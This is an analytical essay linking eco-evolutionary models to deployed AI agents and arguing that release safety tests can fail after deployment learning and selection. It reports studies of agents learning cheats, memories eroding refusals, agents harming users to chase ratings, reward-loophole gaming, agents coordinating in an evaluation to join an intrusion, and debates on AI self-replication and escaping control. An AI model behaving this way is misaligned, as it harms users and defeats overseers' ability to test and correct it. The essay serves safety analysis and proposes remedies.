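Prey evolution can save the predator. In *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction*, rotifers under salt stress declined and then recovered when the algae they ate could evolve. The recovery followed an increase in the algae that were easier to eat, but this link appeared at only one of the salt concentrations.

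### Yeast that feed each other

In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) studied yeast that grow on table sugar. Cooperators make an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars, but about 99% of these drift away to other cells. Cheaters lack the gene for the enzyme and live on what the cooperators release.

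Cheaters grow faster in a dense population, where simple sugars are plentiful, because they don't have to make the enzyme, but cooperators grow faster in a sparse one because they keep the remaining 1%. So population size determines which type selection favors, and the number of cooperators determines whether the population can grow.

Every day, Sanchez and Gore moved 1/667 of each culture into fresh liquid. Over five days, or about 50 generations, most of the 60 cultures that started large enough spiraled toward a mix with about 9% cooperators. Cultures that started too small died out because selection increased the share of cooperators too slowly to save them.

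The mixed populations were almost as large as populations of cooperators alone, but much less robust. When Sanchez and Gore diluted them 32,000-fold for one day, all six cooperator populations survived and all six mixed ones died. In another test, they made conditions permanently harsher by raising the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold.

| Population | Sudden change | Change in two steps |
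|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only | 6 of 6 survived | 6 of 6 survived |
| Cooperators and cheaters | 1 of 6 survived | 6 of 6 survived |

The final conditions were the same in both columns, but with an intermediate step, the mixed populations had time to adjust to the milder deterioration before facing the full one.

### A game that changes its own payoffs

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, add an environment to the replicator equation. Let $x$ be the share of cooperators, and let $n$ be the state of a shared resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). Then

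$$\varepsilon \frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\big[r_C(x,n) - r_D(x,n)\big],$$

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = n(1-n)\big[\theta x - (1-x)\big].$$

In the upper equation, the bracket is the difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs, which depends on the resource. The factor $x(1-x)$ makes selection fastest when both types are common and stops it when only one type remains. When $\varepsilon$ is small, strategies change quickly compared with the resource. In the lower equation, cooperators restore the resource at rate $\theta x$ and defectors deplete it at rate $1-x$, while $n(1-n)$ keeps the resource's state between 0 and 1.

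In one of their examples, an abundant resource makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a depleted one reverses the advantage so that cooperating is always better. Cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors deplete it, so $\theta = 2$. The equations become

$$\varepsilon \frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1+x)(1-2n), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = n(1-n)(3x-1).$$

When cooperators are few and the resource is depleted, $n$ is below 1/2, so cooperation spreads. Once cooperators exceed a third of the population, the resource begins to recover. When $n$ passes 1/2, defectors do better than cooperators, and the share of cooperators falls. After it drops below a third, the resource declines again and the cycle starts over. Cooperation creates the abundance that favors defection, so the cycle occurs without any outside event.

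With these symmetrical payoffs, the population repeats the same loop forever. With other payoffs, it can spiral inward to a stable mix or outward into ever larger swings, spending longer and longer near each extreme. Weitz and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 10 in examples of both and found that speed never changed whether the population spiraled inward or outward.

### When speed decides between a stable mix and cycles

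Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, found that speed can matter if the environment also changes by itself, as when fish breed or pollution clears. In the pollution version of their model,

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \varepsilon(x - n),$$

where $x$ is now the share that uses the low-impact strategy, and the pollutant's decay rate is set to 1. The environment moves toward the state that the current population would eventually produce. A small $\varepsilon$ again means a slow environment.

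The outcome depends on four incentives to switch strategy. Tilman and colleagues describe a switch to the high-impact strategy in a rich environment as a gold rush, and a switch to the low-impact strategy in a poor environment as an environmental movement. The table shows the payoff gains in one of their examples.

| Switch | Gain for the first to switch | Gain for joining when everyone else has switched |
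|---|---|---|
| Gold rush | 2 | 1 |
| Environmental movement | 1 | 3 |

When all four gains are positive, cycles require the product of the gains from joining to exceed the product of the gains from leading. Here the products are 3 and 2, so cycles are possible. Weitz and colleagues' condition for growing swings reduces to the same comparison. In their symmetrical example both products are 2, so the swings neither grow nor shrink.

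In Tilman and colleagues' model, cycles also require a slow environment. With the gains above, the low-impact strategy's advantage is

$$(1-n)(1+2x) - n(1+x),$$

which is zero when $x$ and $n$ are both about 0.58. If $x$ rises slightly above this point, the advantage grows, because joining a movement pays more than leading one. A fast environment soon improves enough to cancel this advantage. A slow one lets the population overshoot. Linearizing the equations puts the boundary at $\varepsilon \approx 0.065$, so the mix is stable above this value and cycles appear below it.

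The resource in Weitz and colleagues' model lacks this stabilizing pull. At their balance point, $n$ does not return after a small change in $n$ alone, because the resource changes only when the mix of strategies changes. Changing the speed therefore makes a spiral faster or slower but can't reverse its direction.

An environment that recovers slowly does not always produce cycles. In Tilman and colleagues' basic fishery model, fishers gain as much from leading a change in method as from joining one, and the population settles however slowly the environment recovers. Cycles can appear if fishers learn from one another and a method becomes more efficient as more of them use it, because this raises the gain from joining.

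They also reinterpret an earlier model by David Rand and colleagues, in which some agents decide automatically and others use extra resources to deliberate. Deliberating agents make their shared environment more stable, which makes deliberation less useful, so automatic agents spread. The environment then deteriorates and deliberation becomes useful again. Flexible AI systems might undermine their own advantage in the same way if they made tasks so uniform that a cheaper, fixed system could do them.

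### Collapse before the tipping point

The yeast survived gradual deterioration better than sudden deterioration. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) explains how the speed of change can affect survival. One of its models describes a population that grows more slowly when it is small, which biologists call an Allee effect. In this model, environmental stress rises at a constant rate and then stays at its maximum, while the population evolves to tolerate it.

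Without evolution, this population collapses when stress exceeds a tipping point of 1.95. Given enough time, adaptation raises the tipping point to 2.2. If stress rises to 2.0 over 100 days and stays there, the population survives. If the same rise takes 50 days, the population collapses because adaptation raises the tipping point too slowly to keep it above the stress.

More inherited variation lets the population evolve faster, which can prevent the collapse at values between 1.95 and 2.2. It isn't needed at lower values and cannot help at higher ones. Chaparro-Pedraza found the same pattern in models of predators and of shallow lakes, but noted that nobody had documented this kind of collapse in a natural ecosystem.

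In some simulations, the population nearly disappeared but recovered because it kept evolving even with few members left. Real populations can die out, which ends their evolution. The AI equivalent would be a company retiring a struggling lineage before an improved version was ready.

An AI system that learns from users' reactions could plausibly have its own Allee effect. If it lost users, it would receive less feedback and improve more slowly, which might drive away more users. Whether any AI product has come close to such a collapse is an empirical question. Variation among versions would also affect how quickly the population could respond. In the replicator equation for two versions, the shares change at a rate proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is one version's share. This product is 0.25 when the shares are equal and 0.0099 when one version has 99%, so the same payoff difference initially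 changes the shares about 25 times as fast from equal shares.

### The loop for AI systems

AI systems learn in use, operators replace versions, and users, tasks and defenses change in response. These three processes can form a loop. Direct evidence supports some of the links between them, but others remain conjecture.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in use changes what agents do | One visible accepted cheat raised cheating by gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% | Measured |
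| Agents change the code that later agents work on | Developers merged more than 80% of the Copilot agent's proposed changes | Measured, but not its effect on later agents |
| Operators respond to learned behavior | Cursor changed Composer's reward after finding two loopholes | Documented at one company |
| Learning changes which version users keep | GitHub measured merged changes, not users' choice of agent | Conjecture |
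| Users give agents different tasks because of what the agents have done | Plausible from everyday use | Conjecture |
| The changed environment favors a different version | Algae and yeast show that this can happen | Conjecture for AI |

Composer is the closest example of an AI system changing the environment that selects it. The model learned to avoid risky edits, Cursor noticed and changed the reward, and later checkpoints trained under the new reward. The system and its environment affected each other, but most of the change probably came from training rather than selection between checkpoints.

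Vaid's teams completed a different part of the loop: the record that agents wrote changed how later agents behaved, without any replacement of versions.

### When predictions change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers have a formal theory of systems that alter their own data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that customers may change their finances to get a better score, which stops the model's predictions from working.

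Let $\phi$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the distribution of data that appears after the model's release. The company then retrains the model on those data:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathrm{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\phi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on an example $Z$. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that *it* would produce.

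Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic can describe a platform that predicts whether an agent will complete a task. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The platform gives easy tasks a success chance of $0.5 + \phi$ and hard ones $0.5 - \phi$. Users prepare a task more carefully when the prediction is high and less carefully when it is low, so the true chances are $0.5 \pm (0.2 + 0.25\phi)$. Each round of retraining gives

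$$\phi_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.25\phi_t.$$

If the platform first predicts a 70% success rate on easy tasks, the actual rate is 75%. It then predicts 75%, and the actual rate is 76.25%. Predictions and results converge at the stable point, about 76.7%.

The performatively optimal model predicts a 90% success rate for easy tasks, but only 80% succeed. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 compared with 0.179), because its exaggerated predictions make results more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A company that judged the platform only by this error would prefer the version that misinformed users.

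Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data don't change too much in response to changes in the model. In the task example, each round shrinks the remaining gap to a quarter of its size. If users' response were larger than the change that caused it, the gap would grow.

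Basic performative prediction assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times. It therefore leaves out environments that retain the effects of earlier releases, such as a codebase that poor code has damaged or a user who no longer trusts the agent. In Tilman and colleagues' model, by contrast, the same mix of strategies can occur in a rich environment at one time and a poor one at another. Basic performative prediction also includes only one model, so versions don't compete.

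*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) models users who stay or leave according to the quality of the predictions they receive, so learning drives selection between groups of *users*. With unlimited data and computation, learning tends to reinforce the dominance of the fittest group. Under more realistic limits, several groups can coexist.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting in which a model's operator and the people the model judges both learn over time. Whichever side adapts more slowly leads, and the other responds to it. A company that releases a model every two months may be setting rules for users to work around, while one that updates every five hours may mostly be responding to what users do. Zrnic and colleagues found cases in which both sides did better when the people led.

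### Learning can steady the loop or set it swinging

Most models of games with environmental feedback let strategies change only through selection. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) examines what happens when individuals can also adapt to their previous interactions. Tilman and colleagues' equations can show why the effects of this adaptation may depend on what AI agents learn from.

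Suppose two versions of a coding agent share a memory. The careful version checks notes before using them and writes reliable ones, while the quick version uses notes unchecked and writes its own carelessly. Let $x$ be the careful version's share and $n$ the reliability of the memory, and suppose the payoff gains are those in the gold-rush table. The quick version does better when the notes are reliable, and the careful version does better when they are unreliable. Checking is even more beneficial when other agents check too, perhaps because they leave pointers to the relevant lines.

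As old notes expire, the memory comes to reflect the agents now in use. Suppose operators shift work between versions fast enough that a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of their shares of the work by 2.7 each day. The boundary of $\varepsilon \approx 0.065$ then corresponds to notes that last about 15 days on average. If notes last 20 days, the two versions take turns dominating. If operators shift work at a seventh of that speed, the versions take turns only if notes last more than about 15 weeks, so 20-day notes lead to a stable mix.

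In a variant of the model, both versions learn from the state of the memory. They follow their innate habits in 80% of tasks, and in the other 20% they are more likely to be careful the worse the notes are. Learning makes the versions more alike, which weakens selection between them, and it also repairs the memory sooner. The boundary for cycles moves from 15 days to about 30, so 20-day notes no longer produce them. Yamamichi describes similar results from models in biology, which suggest that plasticity stabilizes population cycles better than evolution does because it responds sooner.

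Learning from other agents' success could have the opposite effect. If operators shift work slowly enough for a stable mix, but agents copy whichever habit has recently earned more, behavior spreads much as it does under selection, only faster. If agents copy seven times as fast as operators shift work, the 20-day notes are again too slow to prevent cycles.

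## Whether checks made before release still hold after learning and selection

Cycles like these start only once agents are in use, and by then their developers have usually finished the main safety tests. There is an argument that the results of those tests can stop describing the population. It has four premises:

1. Tests before release mostly measure innate behavior.
2. Deployment learning can change behavior that matters for safety.
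3. Operators and users copy and keep versions according to how well they perform in use.
4. Later versions inherit some of what earlier ones learned.

If all four are true, a population of AI systems can move toward behavior that no release test examined.

The first three premises are enough for a weaker version of this conclusion. Suppose versions A and B both break a safety rule in 1% of tasks at release. After some months of use, A breaks it in 2% of tasks and B in 10%, because B has learned shortcuts that also make it more productive. In each round, operators replace each copy of A with 1 new copy and each copy of B with 1.2 on average. If the two versions start with equal shares, experienced agents break the rule in 6% of tasks on average. After ten rounds, B makes up 86% of the population and the average is 8.9%, although every new copy still starts at 1%. This is a harmful case of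 the Baldwin effect, because selection spreads the design that is more likely to learn shortcuts, even though no version inherits them.

### What release tests measure

Medical regulators already have to deal with AI that keeps changing after approval. According to *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, they designed their approval systems for products with fixed performance.

Release tests can also miss rare failures in a system that never changes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, call the evaluation of complex AI "phenotypic", meaning that testers judge a system by its behavior. If a system fails once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If users then gave the system a million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times daily.

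The philosopher Maarten Boudry acknowledges this risk but points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their visible traits for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for systems that learn, because a breeder can watch a dog grow up before deciding whether to breed from it, whereas a release test ends before the AI system has any experience in use.

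Some tests include learning, occasionally by accident. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a software registry they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation exposed behavior that tests of single agents could have missed. But it covered only one shared history, whereas deployed agents accumulate a different history with each user.

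### What happened when agents accumulated memory

The most detailed evidence for the second premise comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They built a coding agent, SE-Agent, on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through a set of real software bugs three times. The agent summarized its attempts as strategies for later use. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests it carried out.

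| Condition | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its learned strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With the strategies and a warning to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model's weights stayed the same, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. When the agent had memory but no warning, it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining 25% of cases. Some of those may have been failed attempts, which a more capable agent could complete. The comparison doesn't show whether the lessons weakened the refusals or any long set of coding advice would have done so.

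Shao and colleagues also found that agents could learn to pursue good ratings at users' expense. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, the record favored reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that harmed users or the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 chose harmful actions least often of the seven models tested. Without the records, none of the models chose them.

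The researchers wrote these records to contain misleading patterns, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often real memories cause harm. In a more natural test, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 simulated rounds of customer service. Its behavior was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Its safety fell sharply at round 60 because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

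Safety declined more gradually when training updated the models' weights. Shao and colleagues tested models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own solutions. Over 200 training steps, the models' safety scores fell, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Because the models did not learn from users, this is only indirect evidence about learning during deployment.

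Later studies found similar problems with memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents (2026)* tested agents in a simulated household, checking their safety every 20 steps. Attack success rose sharply near the start and never returned to its original level, even though every memory came from a harmless task. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. The customer-service agent had stayed safe much longer before it changed, so a first month of deployment without problems would not be good evidence that an agent is stable.

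*MemEvoBench (2026)* found that attacks succeeded much less often when researchers removed a set of memories meant to represent the result of earlier learning. The result was similar with A-MEM, a more realistic memory system. But learning can also help safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents (2026)* describes EchoSafe, which uses a memory of past reflections to adapt safety decisions to their context. The second premise is only that learning *can* change safety, and these experiments support it, but they don't establish how often this happens in commercial products.

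### Breeding, wild evolution and selection for performance

One of Shao and colleagues' experiments also bears on the third premise. It used AFlow, a program that searches for the best-performing way to arrange calls to a language model into a workflow. The researchers ran AFlow for 20 rounds on coding problems and kept the best workflow, which generated three answers independently and then chose among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although no one had selected for harmful answers. The workflow tended to choose detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

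In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a broader warning in PNAS. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication in such environments reliably produces cheating and deception, even in very simple systems.

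According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeding AI systems could also go wrong. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make control harder.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his July reply in PNAS, Boudry argues that AI remains domesticated. His example is chess computers, which have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues object that many different users and companies now select AI systems, and that some may favor engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers developed different crops. If someone breeds a harmful AI, Boudry attributes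 the harm to that person's aims, not to blind evolution.

Today's commercial AI is probably closer to breeding than to wild evolution, as Boudry argues, but the third premise doesn't require blind selection. People had complete control over AFlow's tests and still ended up with a less safe workflow, because they measured only coding performance. Human control makes problems easier to correct, but only if someone notices them. Cursor, for example, changed Composer's reward after the model learned to avoid risky edits.

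The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI is to escaping this control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. Boudry expects some systems to escape eventually but doubts that this would be catastrophic, because defenders would adapt, as they have adapted to computer viruses. Both sides support restrictions on releasing self-replicating agents.

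### Finishing the task or obeying the rule

Brennan and colleagues model a narrower problem, in which an agent sometimes has to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. Selection works as in Lo and Zhao's model, so a lineage does best when its mix of actions matches the mix of rewards. If a sandbox (an isolated test environment) rewards only completed tasks, selection favors a lineage that always chooses the task. When that lineage moves to an environment where people sometimes reward obeying the rule, it dies out the first time they do.

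A designer could instead give fixed weights to the task and the rule. Let $u_T$ be the value of finishing the task and $u_C$ the importance of the rule. In Brennan and colleagues' numerical example, the best fixed weights give the following chance of breaking the rule:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.18u_T - 2.98u_C)}}.$$

For a rule with $u_C = 2.5$, the chance is 4% when the task is worth 2 and 97% when it is worth 5. A release test using only low-value tasks would make this agent look fairly safe.

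A learner can avoid this problem by estimating from experience how often people reward each action in each situation. Brennan and colleagues call this *socialization*. Suppose people have rewarded the rule in all $n_H$ of the agent's past encounters with a situation, and the agent then meets the same situation $n$ times in a sandbox that rewards only the task. If it started with no preference, its chance of breaking the rule becomes

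$$f = \frac{1 + n}{2 + n_H + n}.$$

After 1,000 lessons from people, the agent needs 1,000 sandbox encounters before it breaks the rule half the time. The first violation is likely to come much sooner. While $n$ is small, the chance of a violation at each encounter is about $n/n_H$, so these chances add up to about $n^2/2n_H$. A violation becomes more likely than not when this sum reaches $\ln 2$, at

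$$n \approx \sqrt{2n_H \ln 2},$$

or about 37 encounters. With 100 copies running at once, it takes only four. A test of what the agent *usually* does could therefore still give a good result after violations had begun.

Memory also determines how long the good behavior lasts. If the agent instead moves its behavior 10% of the way toward each new lesson, a sandbox can reverse the agent's preference within seven encounters, however many lessons people gave it before. Small neural networks showed a similar contrast. One that kept training on its whole history broke the rules 12% of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation, while networks that learned to predict the rewarded action from only the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters per situation.

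Brennan and colleagues propose testing this on a language model, and caution that small networks may not behave the same way. They also assume in their model that agents can't influence what the environment rewards, and they leave out options such as asking a person what to do.

### Inheritance can expose a habit or hide it

The fourth premise can strengthen or weaken the conclusion. If a new model starts from weights that contain a bad habit, the habit is innate in that model, so a release test can find it. But if a user's old memories move to the new model after it has passed its tests, the model may never be tested with those memories. Copilot's shared notes and ChatGPT's transferred conversations make this possible.

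Learned behavior doesn't always carry over from one agent to another. In Vaid's experiments, a fresh agent that received only another agent's notes was much less affected by an accepted cheat than an agent that continued the same conversation.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) studies inheritance through training on other models' output. In the simplest case, a model trained on its predecessor's output follows the Wright–Fisher process, biology's standard description of random change in a finite population. Good behavior can disappear this way even if nothing selects against it. If a particular refusal appears in one of every 1,000 outputs and the successor trains on 1,000 outputs, the chance that none contains the refusal is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Verified real data can restore lost behavior, and Gilestro found that the number of such examples matters,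 not their share of the training data.

Combining several parent models can also weaken the behaviors they pass on. Gilestro found that training on the average of the parents' outputs canceled the benefit of having several parents, while methods that kept each parent's strongest contribution preserved that benefit. Averaging might therefore weaken a bad behavior that came from one parent, but it could also weaken a useful safety behavior.

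### What the remedies would cost

Several remedies could break the argument at different points.

| Remedy | Premise it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test after learning | 1 | Testers can't reproduce every user's history |
| Reset memory | 2 | The agent loses useful lessons |
| Evaluate every update | 1 and 4 | Updates take longer, and false alarms block some good ones |
| Keep older versions for comparison | 3 | Operators have to maintain and run them |
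| Limit what later versions inherit | 4 | Successors have to relearn |

Testing after learning is the most direct response to the first premise, but small tests can miss a change. Shao and colleagues checked their customer-service agent with ten questions at a time. If an agent became unsafe in 20% of cases, it would still answer all ten questions safely about 11% of the time. More questions would reduce that risk, but testers would still have to choose which histories to give the agent. Brennan and colleagues suggest increasing the value of the task while keeping the rule the same, to see whether a large enough reward makes the agent break it.

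Resetting memory can remove a bad lesson completely if the lesson exists only there. It doesn't reverse weight updates or repair code that the agent has already changed. It also loses the benefits of memory, which in GitHub's experiment amounted to seven more merged changes per hundred. Resetting can reduce safety if the agent learned good conduct from its users, which is why Brennan and colleagues recommend keeping such experience. Shao and colleagues' warning to treat memories as references keeps the memories but only partly restored safety, lowering the average rate of harmful choices in the cases with misleading feedback from 71.8% to 51.4%. Extra safety training raised the safety score of one model that had trained on its own solutions from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

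Evaluating every update is easier for weights than for memory. Cursor could test the roughly 270 checkpoints it might release between two Claude Opus models, though a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly stop two or three of them. With memory, a single sentence can be an update. The customer-service agent changed after one highly rated refund, so a company that tested only large updates could miss the one that changed the agent's behavior. Testing every new note for millions of users would probably be too expensive, so a company would have to test a sample.

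Slow changes are easier to detect when each new version is compared with a fixed older one, not only with the last. For a fair comparison, the two versions need similar tasks and memories. Keeping older versions also preserves behavior that selection might otherwise eliminate. This matters because, in Lo and Zhao's model, learning toward a wrong target settles on the wrong behavior, and only a surviving lineage with the right behavior can correct it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that recovery from a bad update requires a record of where each component came from and a way to restore its previous version.

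Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose similar records for prompts, memories, tools and model merges. They also want developers to be able to revoke agent variants, and they want a ban on agents deploying themselves without supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and call for complete, centralized control of AI reproduction, because imperfect control favors systems that can evade it. Such control would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy.

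Developers could also build in prohibitions that later learning cannot change. In Brennan and colleagues' model, this prevents every violation, but a mistaken prohibition can wipe out a lineage. If people want the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage that never takes it dies out after an average of 20 encounters. Brennan and colleagues therefore favor such prohibitions only where the designer is sure of the rule.

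Limiting inheritance would not stop version B from spreading in the first example, because its successors never inherited the shortcuts. Operators would have to penalize rule-breaking when deciding which version to keep. If each percentage point of violations reduced a version's copies by 0.025 per round, A and B would both leave 0.95 copies, and any larger penalty would favor A. Operators would need to measure violations after the agents had learned, because the two versions look the same at release.
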